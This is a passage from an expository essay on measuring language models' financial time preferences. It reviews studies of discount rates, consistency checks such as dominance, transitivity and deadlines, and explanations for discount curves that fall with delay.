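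Gemini 3 Pro Preview was also the only model to treat men's and women's names differently, with average discount rates of 12.3 percent for men's names and 13.0 percent for women's. The gap amounts to about 80 cents on a 100-dollar choice. It may be due to chance, because Fish and colleagues compared names by both race and gender for each of six models, and twelve independent comparisons have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold.

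Changing the names is also an easy test, because a name gives a model almost no reason to choose differently. The result doesn't show that the discount rates would stay the same if the prompt changed from "choose for a user" to "advise this user", or if the amount changed from 100 dollars to 10,000.

### The Kirby questionnaire

Psychologists often measure discounting with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kris Kirby and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has 27 items, each a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one after a stated number of days. The score is k, the steepness of the hyperbolic discount curve. If someone values the two payments in an item equally, then:

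k = (later payment / sooner payment − 1) / delay in days

Someone who values 20 dollars now and 55 dollars in 7 days equally has a k of 0.25 per day. To score a set of answers, a researcher tries values of k that fall between those of neighbouring items and picks the one that matches the most answers.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports a k of 0.0016 for a Claude model, a Gemini model and the small open model Qwen3-8B, and a k of 0.0025 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Kirby's human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, and a group of heroin users had a k of about 0.025. On this measure, the models look far more patient than people.

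They look impatient compared with market interest rates. For each k, the table shows the payment in 365 days that would be worth the same as 100 dollars now.

| Chooser | k per day | Indifference amount in a year | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 158.40 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 191.25 | 91.3% |
| Human comparison group | 0.013 | 574.50 | 474.5% |
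| Heroin users | 0.025 | 1,012.50 | 912.5% |

A model with a k of 0.0016 would take 100 dollars now over 150 in a year, although even someone with credit card debt at 22.36 percent should wait for anything above 122.36. These figures extend the curve to a full year, but the conclusion also holds for shorter waits. For one item's delay of 160 days, the same model would require 125.60 dollars for each 100 given up.

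The questionnaire makes such scores hard to avoid because it barely covers ordinary interest rates. One item offers 54 dollars now or a larger amount in 117 days, and even one extra dollar is a return of 5.9 percent a year, compounded yearly. On 20 dollars over 7 days, one extra dollar is a return of more than 1,000 percent a year, while an annual return of 4.62 percent would add less than 2 cents. Items in whole dollars can therefore distinguish between people with very high discount rates, which suits research on addiction, but they can't show whether a model's rate is 4 percent or 9 percent.

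The scoring is also coarse. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B all received the same k and the same consistency score of 93 percent (25 of 27 answers), which may mean only that they switched between the same two neighbouring items. Fish and colleagues found overall rates of 5.3 to 11.4 percent for six Claude models, so the questionnaire's 58 percent is poor evidence of how a Claude model would treat a user's savings.

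The wording also differed. The prompt for the Qwen models told each one that it was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, and allowed only a one-word answer. Because this prompt asks the model to imitate a person, a score of 0.0016 shows that it failed to imitate people, whatever the score suggests about patience.

### Searching for the switch in each item

The same researchers tried a more precise method on the two Qwen models. They kept each item's immediate sum and delay the same and varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find where the model changed its answer. Each payment they tried halved the remaining range.

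The Qwen models now looked less patient than people. For Qwen3-4B, the median k across items was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and above the human value of 0.013. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.057, about 36 times its questionnaire score, although the search found a switch in only 8 of the 27 items.

This kind of search assumes that a model takes the money now whenever the later payment is below some amount and waits whenever it is above that amount. If the answers switch back and forth, the search still finds one switch, but which one depends on the payments it tries. When Qwen3-4B had to write out its reasoning while playing a heroin user in treatment, it took 47 dollars now over 924 dollars in 160 days, but waited for 925. Its written reasoning supported taking the money now in both cases. The researchers ran the models without randomness, so repeating the question would not have shown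 how reliably the model switched at that amount.

Leaving out items with no switch can also make a model look more patient than it is. Qwen3-4B favored immediate money more strongly when it had to explain its choices. In 17 of the 27 items, the search found no switch even when the delayed sum was 20 times the immediate one. In one of them, the model chose 31 dollars now over 620 dollars in a week. But its mean k fell from 0.076 to 0.043, because the mean covered only the ten items with a switch. A median that counted the other 17 as "above the limit" would have shown that the model had become less patient.

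### Inferring patience from savings advice

A savings plan is closer to what people ask AI models for. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing, and then simulated people who followed a model's advice every year from age 22.

In each simulated year, the researchers took a prompt from someone similar to the simulated person in age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the written advice into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's pay and investment returns at random. In one example, the advice to a 26-year-old with $62,223 in after-tax income amounted to spending $44,378 and saving $17,845.

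To infer patience, the researchers used a standard economic model of lifetime saving. They looked for the discount factor and attitude to risk that would lead a person in that model to build up similar wealth and hold a similar share of it in stocks.

| Model giving the advice | Prompts | Yearly discount factor | Implied pure time preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Written by survey participants | 1.034 | −3.3% |
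| GPT-5.2 | Structured, written by researchers | 0.990 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written by survey participants | 1.054 | −5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Written by survey participants | 1.032 | −3.1% |

A discount factor above 1 means that next year's well-being counts for more than this year's, which is unusually patient. These figures apply to well-being, so they are not comparable with those of Fish and colleagues, which apply to money. A model can therefore recommend very high saving and still discount dated payments at 5 percent without contradicting itself.

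It is doubtful that the advice reflects patience. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the advice may allow for people saving less than they are told to or wanting to leave money to heirs, though participants rarely mentioned heirs. Much of the advice also followed simple rules. GPT-5.2 recommended saving rates that were multiples of ten 31 percent of the time, and over 98 percent of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4 percent of savings, a popular rule of thumb.

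GPT-5.2's advice after a job loss is the strongest evidence that it was following rules of thumb. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 advised them to cut spending by a similar proportion, even if they had enough savings to avoid it. A patient planner would draw on those savings, having built them up partly for such a year. A rule of saving a fixed share of income would produce both the large fortunes and the sudden cuts.

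The prompt affected the discount factor more than the choice of model did. With a structured prompt that fully described the person's finances and mentioned planning over a lifetime, GPT-5.2's discount factor fell by 0.044. This was twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the three models on the participants' own prompts.

### Errors that look like impatience

Mistakes and habits can affect the simpler experiments too. Suppose a model choosing between 100 dollars now and a payment in a month takes the money now for the four lowest of Fish and colleagues' 50 offers and waits for the other 46. Its annual discount rate is about 5 percent. If it answers one question in five at random, it will take the money now about eight times instead of four, because there are far more high offers to get wrong than low ones. An experimenter who estimates the rate by counting "now" answers will get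 about 10 percent.

Fitting a step, as Fish and colleagues do, avoids this problem when errors are equally likely in both directions, because the model still waits more than half the time for the same payments. It protects less against one-sided errors. In the earlier worked example, if the model also ignored the amounts and took the money now in one run in five, the fitted switch would move from 106 dollars to about 106.40.

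A model's tendency to repeat its last answer can also distort the result. Suppose an experimenter offers 101, 102, 103 dollars and so on in one conversation. A model that would otherwise switch at 105 might keep taking the money now until 108, and seem to have a discount rate of 8 percent instead of 5. Starting from the highest offer would make the rate seem too low. Fish and colleagues avoided both errors by asking each question in a separate conversation.

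Short planning is harder to detect. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied it in games of up to five rounds, in which a model and a scripted partner share resources. A model that contributes little may care little about its partner, give later rounds less weight, or look no further than the current round. They therefore estimate these possibilities together, along with the habit of repeating an action and the rate of random choices. The chance that a model takes a given action is:

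chance = (1 − e) × [(1 − w) × F + w × N] + e / n

Here e is the share of purely random choices and n is the number of possible actions. F is the probability that the model chooses the action when it considers all the remaining rounds and discounts later ones. N is the probability when it considers only the current round, which it does in a share w of its decisions. Both F and N allow for repetition and imprecise choice.

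Short planning can be mistaken for discounting. Suppose a model can invest 10 tokens now to get 12 in the next round. If it doesn't discount, but considers only the current round in half its decisions, it will invest half the time. An experimenter who allowed only for discounting and noise would conclude that the model values 12 tokens next round the same as 10 now, a discount rate of 20 percent a round. Raising the reward to 30 tokens would distinguish these explanations, because a model that really discounted at 20 percent would then nearly always invest, while one that ignored the next round in half its decisions would still invest only half the time.

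Abels and colleagues found that the joint estimate predicted choices in new scenarios better than versions that assumed perfect planning. But their discount factor applies to rounds of a game, so it doesn't give an annual rate for money. Their method also starts by assuming that models probably plan well and discount little, which could affect the result where data are sparse.

The same test works for payments of money. If a model takes 100 dollars now over 200 dollars in a year in one run in ten, ordinary discounting probably isn't the reason, and a fitted curve should allow for a fixed share of such answers. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took 100 dollars now over 105 in a month in one of 20 runs, giving up a return of 80 percent a year. The reasons in its answer were that ready cash is useful, that the later payment might not arrive, and that for most users 5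 dollars wouldn't cover the trouble of waiting and keeping track of the payment. Making the later payment certain and automatic in the prompt would show whether the second and third reasons had affected its choice.

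## Checking for inconsistencies that are errors at any interest rate

A model that chooses 100 dollars now over 105 dollars in a month might suit a user with urgent bills. If it also chooses 95 dollars in a month over 100 dollars now, interest rates and impatience cannot explain its choices. An experimenter can check for inconsistencies like this without knowing the principal's saving or borrowing rate. The table lists six checks.

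| Check | Example of a violation | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Choosing 95 dollars in a year over 100 now | Lower tax next year, or nowhere safe to keep cash |
| Monotonicity | Usually waiting for 106 dollars but rarely for 110 | The larger promise looks less credible |
| Single switching | Waiting for 105 dollars, refusing to wait for 106, then waiting for 107 | The options are worth about the same |
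| Order | Choosing 100 now or 106 in a year, depending on which comes first | The options are worth about the same |
| Transitivity | Preferring 100 now to 106 in one year, 106 in one year to 113 in two, and 113 in two years to 100 now | The options are worth about the same |
| Deadline | Needing money by June and choosing a payment due in December | The principal can sell the later payment or borrow against it |

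All six assume that the principal's circumstances stay the same from one question to the next. They also need repeated runs, because a model that answers partly at random will occasionally break any rule.

### Less money later

Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded a clear case in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user in treatment, chose 54 dollars in 117 days over 54 dollars now, and explained that the delay might help with impulse control. That reasoning fits the role, but it would not justify the same choice by a model handling a company's invoices.

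Many experiments cannot detect this error. Fish and colleagues' later payments all exceeded 100 dollars, so a model that always waited would have looked patient. *Utility Engineering* (2025) could detect the error because it offered models 1,000 dollars now or later sums that started at 500 dollars, but its main analysis left out models without a consistent discount curve. Excluding them makes sense when estimating discount rates, but the remaining models will look more orderly than models in general.

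An experimenter can measure how often a model slips by mixing in questions with obvious answers, such as a choice between 100 dollars and 50 dollars today. A model that slips in 5 percent of runs has a 64 percent chance of giving at least one bad answer in 20 runs, but only a 1.6 percent chance of giving four or more. Choosing 95 dollars in a month over 100 dollars now in four of 20 runs would therefore be good evidence of a violation.

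Even a question with an obvious answer needs a principal, someone the model is choosing for. In an example from *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-8B had to choose between 20 and 30 dollars. It reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that "indifferent" was correct, but then answered 30 dollars.

Answers that look reasonable one at a time can also imply a dominance error when combined. Suppose a model values 100 dollars now the same as 110 dollars in a month, and also the same as 108 dollars in a year. It should then prefer 109 dollars in a year to 110 dollars in a month, even though the first payment is both smaller and later.

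*Sparks of Rationality* found this pattern in Qwen3-4B. It varied the delay and the premium, meaning the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one, and fitted a surface to the answers:

chance of waiting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × delay + c × premium)))

For a chooser who discounts, b is negative and c is positive, so the premium needed to keep the chance at 50 percent rises with the delay. The premium fell with the delay for Qwen3-4B but rose as expected for the larger Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-8B discounted only weakly over short delays.

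The formula allows only straight lines of equal chance, so a few odd answers at long delays could tilt the whole surface. Asking Qwen3-4B to choose between 110 dollars in a month and 109 dollars in a year would be a more direct test. Still, the model produced this surface with written reasoning switched on. *Sparks of Rationality* found models most consistent on general tests of rational choice in that setting, though doing well on those tests does not guarantee sensible choices about delay.

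### Switching back and forth

In the earlier worked example, the share of runs in which the model waits a year rises steadily, from 10 percent at 104 dollars to 95 percent at 108. But in a single pass through the list, the model has a 32 percent chance of switching more than once. One list with multiple switches is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

Repeating each question helps, but dips still occur by chance. Suppose a model chooses to wait half the time for each of two neighbouring offers. If each offer is presented 20 times, the model will wait at least three fewer times for the larger offer in 21 percent of experiments, and at least seven fewer times in 2 percent. A list of 50 offers has 49 neighbouring pairs, so a few dips are likely even in a model with no fault.

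Rios-Sialer and colleagues found an example in the choice described earlier, between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the later payment in all 32 answers when it was 300,000 dollars, but in only 30 of 32 when it was 500,000. The drop could be chance, since two refusals of the later payment placed at random among those 64 answers would both fall in the 500,000-dollar group about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.4 chose the later payment 62.5 percent of the time at 100,000 dollars and every time at the two larger sums, as expected.

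A larger dip in acceptance could still be reasonable. A stranger who offers 2,000 dollars next month in place of 100 today sounds like a fraudster, so a careful adviser might recommend accepting 110 but refusing 2,000. Guaranteeing the payment in the prompt removes this reason to refuse.

### Swapped options and circular choices

If two options are worth about the same, either answer is fine and the order may break the tie. It is an error if the order still changes the answer when one option is much better. For a user who saves at 4 percent and borrows at 9, 200 dollars in a year is so much better than 100 now that the order should make no difference.

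*Sparks of Rationality* offered a choice between 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow, presented the options in both orders, and allowed the answer "indifferent". In one recorded run, Qwen3-8B calculated that 100 dollars might earn about 5 cents overnight, so waiting was better. Its reasoning then became less certain because the question gave no interest rate, and it answered "indifferent". Giving that answer in both orders would be consistent but still poor advice. Five percent in a day is far above ordinary interest rates, so the missing rate did not matter.

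Circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, are harder to excuse. Impatience, urgent need and the effort of waiting all affect how much an option is worth, but as long as each option has one value, always choosing the more valuable option cannot produce a circle.

Circles can appear by chance when the options are close in value. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each in 60 percent of runs. Asking about each pair once produces a circle 24 percent of the time, almost as often as coin tosses would. Taking the majority answer from 20 runs per pair cuts this to 8.5 percent, and 100 runs per pair cut it to 1.6 percent.

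*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test. If a model chooses A over B in 70 percent of runs and B over C in 80 percent, it should choose A over C in at least 80 percent. Any model with a single ranking and independent random errors obeys this rule. On every dataset, all the models tested broke it more often than such errors could explain.

Studies of other kinds of judgment also find circles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which had language models compare long written answers, GPT-4o chose in a circle in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3 percent. The order in which options are presented can contribute. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), one set of Llama 4's moral choices fitted a consistent ranking in one order but formed a circle when the options were swapped. These studies do not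 show how often models choose in circles between dated payments, where the amounts and dates are explicit.

### Missing a deadline

A deadline can make one option right, however patient the principal is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this on 30 models with 960 prompts each. The models again chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Nine-tenths of the prompts included a time horizon, from one month to 50 years, and an instruction to choose the option with the greatest benefit for that horizon. The order of the options, their labels and the scenario also varied.

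With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the 20,000 dollars arrives before it ends. The table shows how often four of the models chose the later payment.

| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
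| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% | 82% |

Leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, made the right choice 95 to 100 percent of the time at the three horizons that test the deadline. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 almost always picked whichever payment was listed first, which makes its answers look like guesses. Swapping the order of the options at a two-year horizon changed which payment it chose in all 48 pairs of prompts, whereas guessing would have changed the choice in about 24. Its answers at these horizons therefore don't show how patient it is.

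Qwen3-4B missed the deadline more consistently, but its choices may be defensible, because someone due 500,000 dollars in ten years might be able to sell that claim after two years. At an interest rate of 4.86 percent, the claim would then be worth about 342,000 dollars, far more than 20,000. A prompt should therefore rule out selling the later payment or borrowing against it.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues give the Claude models little credit for their scores because the models seemed to follow a crude cutoff, taking the earlier payment for any horizon under ten years. But the later payment arrived in exactly ten years, so this cutoff matches the correct rule. Moving that payment to three years would distinguish a fixed cutoff from correct reasoning, since a model using the ten-year cutoff would then wrongly take the earlier payment at a five-year horizon. The results at 20 and 50 years, when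 both payments arrive in time, are better evidence of shallow reasoning, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to follow the order of the options.

### Dividing a budget between two dates

Economists have a broader check for people who divide a budget as prices change. Suppose a chooser has 100 points to spend on money today and money in a month. In one round, a point buys 1 dollar today or 2 dollars later, and the chooser takes 80 dollars today and 40 later. In another, a point buys 2 dollars today or 1 dollar later, and the chooser takes 40 today and 80 later. In each round, the chooser turned down the other round's split, which would have cost only 80 of the 100 points. No stable preference for more money can explain both choices.

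The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that arise across longer chains of choices. A common score measures how much the budgets must shrink to remove the contradictions. A chooser with no contradictions scores 1, and the score here is 0.8.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 25 rounds of this kind and repeated the set 100 times. In 89 of the 100 sets, the model's choices were fully consistent with each other. Its average score was 0.997, compared with 0.985 for people in a parallel experiment. When the choices were simulated at random, 99.9 percent of simulated subjects were inconsistent, so luck cannot explain the model's results.

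The result depended heavily on the format of the questions. Stating prices as points per unit of money, instead of units per point, cut the average score to 0.884. Offering 11 ready-made splits cut it to 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less. Raising the model's temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference, so sampling noise probably wasn't the cause. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model used familiar patterns, such as an equal split, when the format was unusual. GPT-3.5-Turbo is too old to represent current models, but its sensitivity to format is a good reason to run each check in more than one format.

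### Accepting a job or waiting for a better one

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave open models a harder problem. The model plays an unemployed worker who collects a daily benefit and receives one job offer a day. If the worker accepts an offer, they earn that wage permanently. The prompt gives the benefit, the average and spread of wages, the daily chance of dying, and the goal of maximising lifetime income.

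The worker should never accept a wage below the benefit, because refusing every offer would bring in more. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted such a wage. The worker should also refuse every offer below some switching wage and accept every offer above it.

To allow for mistakes, Cook and colleagues estimated one acceptance rate below the switching wage and another above it. They counted the switching wage as real only if two rates fit the answers better than one, the rate above the switching wage was higher than the rate below it, and the error rate on each side was under 50 percent. The last condition is lenient, since a model could accept 40 percent of the wages it should refuse and still meet it.

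A switching wage also has to match some discount factor. For Gemma 3, 874 of 1,080 switching wages did. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer, and essentially none of its choices matched one. Phi 4 had 700 matches out of 1,029, but Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a version trained to reason at length, had only 273 out of 618. Extra reasoning therefore seems to have hurt here, although it helped in *Sparks of Rationality*. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so a developer would have to test the setting it plans to use.

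The choices that did fit implied average discount factors of about 0.2 to 0.8. Offers arrive daily, so even a factor of 0.8 makes income a week away worth only about a fifth as much as income today. These low factors may reflect poor calculation more than impatience, since a worker who underestimates the chance of a better offer will also accept too early.

Presenting the same mathematical problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset also changed the factor, raising it by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowering it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Some models recognised the job search as a standard economics problem, so Cook and colleagues suspect that textbook knowledge affected these models' answers.

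### Higher rates on small sums

Requiring a higher rate on 10 dollars than on 1,000 can be sensible, even though it looks inconsistent. Suppose a principal saves at 4 percent, and tracking a later payment takes a dollar's worth of effort regardless of the payment's size. The table shows the annual rate the principal should require for waiting.

| Payment available now | Required rate, 1-month wait | Required rate, 1-year wait |
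|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 225% | 14.0% |
| 100 dollars | 17.1% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 dollars | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 10,000 dollars | 4.1% | 4.0% |

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum in one week. It took the earlier money if offered at least 17 cents, but waited if offered 16. That implies an annual discount rate between roughly 1,600 and 4,700 percent, but the choice could be excusable because only 3 or 4 cents were at stake.

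A fixed cost adds the same number of dollars to every indifference amount, so we can test whether it explains a model's higher discount rate on small sums. If the principal can earn 4 percent by saving, and the model requires 14 percent to wait a year for 10 dollars and 9 percent for 100, it requires 1 dollar and 5 dollars more than saving would earn, and a single fixed cost cannot explain both.

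People generally require lower rates on larger sums, a pattern known as the magnitude effect, but researchers disagree about why. *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2013) derives the effect from the rewards a chooser gives up by waiting, which are the same however large the awaited reward is. This explanation fits an animal that stops foraging to wait better than it fits a person expecting a bank transfer, who can keep earning in the meantime. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) suggests that people may get disproportionate pleasure from looking forward to a large reward, but that pleasure would not justify the effect in choices a model makes for a company.

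*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found the magnitude effect in language models too. In the models' internal representations of meaning, large amounts of money lay closer to words about delay and the future. The study proposes that this association makes models more likely to choose to wait when the sums are large. If so, the effect should persist even when waiting takes no effort.

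Stating that the payment is automatic would test this. If an agent chose 10 dollars now over 11 dollars in a year, a principal who saves at 4 percent would lose 60 cents each time, or 6,000 dollars over 10,000 automatic payments.

### What passing the checks shows

If a model passes, some stable preference could describe its choices. That preference may still be costly, and the model may not have compared the options carefully. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model could ignore prices and still earn a perfect score by spending 50 points on each date in every round. The reliability scores in *EconEvals* have the same limitation.

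A model that always takes the earliest payment also passes most of the checks. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 responded to amounts only when both payments had the same date, as if it ranked options by date first and amount second. A model that strictly followed this ranking would never have circular preferences or choose a smaller, later payment, but it would turn down a million dollars tomorrow for one dollar today.

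GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-perfect budget choices also gave up money. Chen and colleagues fitted a preference to these choices, with a weight of 0.504 on money today and 0.496 on money in a month. When the two payments are equal, this amounts to discounting at about 21 percent a year. The fitted preference also favours spreading money across both dates. Offered 100 dollars today, 150 in a month or any proportional mix, someone with this preference would take about 42 dollars today and 87 in a month. A principal who can borrow at 9 percent a year could instead take the 150 and borrow 42 dollars for the month, which would leave them more than 20 dollars better off after repaying the loan.

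## Judging the shape of a model's discount curve

A model can pass every check in the previous section while applying a high annual rate to short delays and a lower one to long delays. Economists often call this pattern irrational because it can lead a chooser to abandon a plan when nothing has changed. But sensible choosers can also have a falling rate, for example when they doubt they will be paid or expect to clear a debt, and they may never abandon their plans.

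### How a falling rate reverses a plan

George Ainslie and Nick Haslam found that most people they asked would rather have a $100 cheque now than a $200 cheque they couldn't cash for two years, but the same people did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight, as Noor reports in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Standard Model* (2009).

Hyperbolic discounting with a k of 0.75 a year produces both answers. The table shows how someone with that k values the two cheques as their dates approach.

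| Time until the 100 dollars is due | Value of the 100 dollars | Value of the 200 dollars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 18.18 | 28.57 | Wait for the 200 |
| 1 year | 57.14 | 61.54 | Wait for the 200 |
| 6 months | 72.73 | 69.57 | Take the 100 |
| None | 100.00 | 80.00 | Take the 100 |

This person plans to wait, but decides not to when the first cheque is about eight months away. Waiting was the better choice for anyone who can borrow at less than 41 percent a year.

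A constant rate prevents the reversal. The 200 dollars always arrives two years after the 100, so at a constant rate r its present value is 2 / (1 + r)² times that of the 100. Waiting is therefore better at every date if r is below 41.4 percent, and at no date if r is above it. Strotz made this argument for constant discounting in 1955, and it applies to a chooser who discounts money only by how far in the future it is.

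### Falling rates without a change of mind

The condition about distance matters because an implied annual rate can fall with delay even when a user's plans are consistent. Suppose a user will pay off a 20 percent loan in a year and then save at 4 percent. To give up 100 dollars now, they should require 120 dollars in one year or 124.80 in two, so their implied annual rate is 20 percent over one year and 11.7 percent over two. After the first year, they will require 104 dollars to delay receiving 100 dollars by another year, as they planned.

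Of the three conditions described earlier, this user meets only time consistency. They break stationarity because the rate differs between near and distant choices made on the same day, and they break time invariance because they will answer the same question differently next year.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, measured how often first-year students in Vancouver met some of these conditions but not others. The students chose between 100 dollars immediately and sums from 99 to 110 dollars a week later. They also chose between 100 dollars in four weeks and the same range of sums in five weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the 100 dollars now available immediately. Halevy paid a few students according to these choices and the rest according to a 10-dollar version. The table classifies the 117 students in the main analysis.

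| Answers on the first day | Kept to their plan | Changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Same switching point for near and distant choices | 41 | 25 |
| Different switching points | 15 | 36 |

The first day's answers would have correctly predicted whether a student changed their mind for only 77 of the 117 students, or 66 percent. Only 22 of the 51 students with different switching points were more impatient about the nearer choice, the pattern a falling discount rate implies.

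A shortage of cash may explain some of the changes. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 every time on at least one of the two lists that offered it. Ten of them had shown no difference between near and distant choices on the first day but later changed their minds.

### Testing a model for reversals

Many tests of models resemble the first day of Halevy's experiment. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests only stationarity. It puts two choices in a single prompt, one between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31, and the other between two payments closer to the present. In 100 runs per model, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always showed the typical human reversal, Llama 3 70B showed it in 93 percent of runs, and GPT-4 never did. These models date from 2023 and 2024.

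However, violating stationarity is better evidence that a model will later reverse its choices than that a student will. A student may choose differently after running short of cash between sessions, but this can't happen to a fixed version of a model. If it receives the same undated prompt next year, with the same settings, it will choose each option with the same probability. Its choices are then time invariant, so if they violate stationarity, they must also be time inconsistent. This inference fails if the prompt includes new facts about the date, interest rates or the user's finances, or if the developer has replaced the model.

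To test for reversals directly, an experimenter can move the stated date while leaving the payment dates alone:

| Today's date in the prompt | Sooner option | Later option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 100 dollars on 1 March 2027 | A larger sum on 1 April 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 100 dollars on 1 March 2028 | A larger sum on 1 April 2028 |
| 1 March 2028 | 100 dollars on 1 March 2028 | A larger sum on 1 April 2028 |

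Each prompt should describe the same user, payer and interest rates. Suppose that in 2027 the model's indifference amount is 103 dollars for a choice made immediately and 101 dollars for a choice to be made in 2028. When asked again in 2028, it gives 103 dollars for the immediate choice. In 2027 the model would therefore plan to wait for 102 dollars, but in 2028 it would refuse to wait. If the 2028 answer were 101 dollars instead, the model would keep to its plan, even though its discount rate falls as the payments get further away.

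The experimenter should run each prompt in a separate conversation, then repeat the last prompt with a record of the model's earlier choice included. An agent that keeps to its plans only when it can see them may work well enough if it has a reliable log.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a 20-step test. At each step, an agent can take one point and stop, or wait. If it waits to the end, it gets two points. The two points get closer with every step, while the one point is always available immediately. Any fixed discount curve that favours waiting at the start, whether exponential or hyperbolic, therefore favours it at every later step. An agent that waits eleven times and then takes the point has either changed its preference or made an error. Error is a serious possibility, because even a low error rate adds up over 20 steps.

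### Uncertain interest rates

Discount rates should fall with delay when long-term savings pay less than short-term ones. In November 2026, long-term US Treasuries paid more than short-term ones, so a model choosing for someone who saves in Treasuries should have used a discount rate that rose slightly with delay.

Uncertainty about interest rates can also make the appropriate rate fall. Suppose the interest rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, and will then stay there. The table shows the value today of 100 dollars at various delays.

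| Delay | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.01 | 93.46 | 96.23 | 3.9% |
| 5 years | 95.15 | 71.30 | 83.22 | 3.7% |
| 50 years | 60.80 | 3.39 | 32.10 | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 36.97 | 0.12 | 18.54 | 1.7% |

At 7 percent, a payment due in 50 years is worth very little today, so almost all of the average value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman used this kind of averaging to argue for low discount rates for the distant future.

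Interest rates also change over time. According to the essay *Hyperbolic discounting*, Doyne Farmer and John Geanakoplos showed in 2009 that if rates rise and fall by random percentages, the best discount curve approaches a hyperbola at very long delays. At short delays it stays close to exponential, because today's rate is a good guide to rates in the near future.

These arguments matter for climate policy or a century-long endowment, but they explain little in most tests of language models. In the table, the equivalent rate falls by less than 0.2 percentage points between one year and five. If a model's rate falls from 25 percent to 9 percent over a similar period, something else must be the cause.

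### An unknown risk of non-payment

Doubt about the payer can produce a much steeper fall. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out an argument that Peter Sozou published in 1998. If a payer has a known and constant risk of default, the chance of payment falls exponentially with delay. If the risk is unknown, the chooser has to average over the possibilities. Tannira and Bettencourt give a general formula for one family of such averages:

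chance of payment = (1 + k × t / n)^(−n)

Here k is the average yearly risk, t is the delay in years, and a larger n means less uncertainty about the risk. When n is 1, the formula is the ordinary hyperbolic curve. As n grows, the curve becomes exponential.

Suppose k is 0.2, n is 1 and interest rates are zero. The chance of payment is 83.3 percent after one year, 50 percent after five and 45.5 percent after six. The chooser should require 120 dollars in a year to give up 100 now, but only 110 dollars in six years to give up 100 in five. The increase is smaller for the later choice because risky payers tend to default early, so one still solvent after five years is probably reliable.

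For the same reason, the chooser need not change their mind. If the payer survives for five years, the chooser will still require 110 dollars to wait for the sixth. Halevy suggests a similar explanation for the students who treated near and distant choices differently but kept to their plans. Some may have distrusted the experimenter at first, and trusted them more if the money was still available four weeks later.

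A model that starts a new conversation without the payer's record would lose this information. It would require 120 dollars again and might abandon an earlier plan to wait for 115. A test that moves the stated date should therefore include the fact that the payer has stayed solvent.

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account leaves out impatience. If that account fully explained a model's discount curve, the model should not discount a payment that the prompt guarantees.

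### Expecting to have more money later

In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, the median participant valued 15 dollars now the same as 20 dollars in a month, 50 in a year or 100 in ten years. These answers imply continuously compounded annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

Noor shows that someone with no pure time preference could give the same answers if they expected to have more to spend later. The required increase depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as their spending rises, which the parameter a measures:

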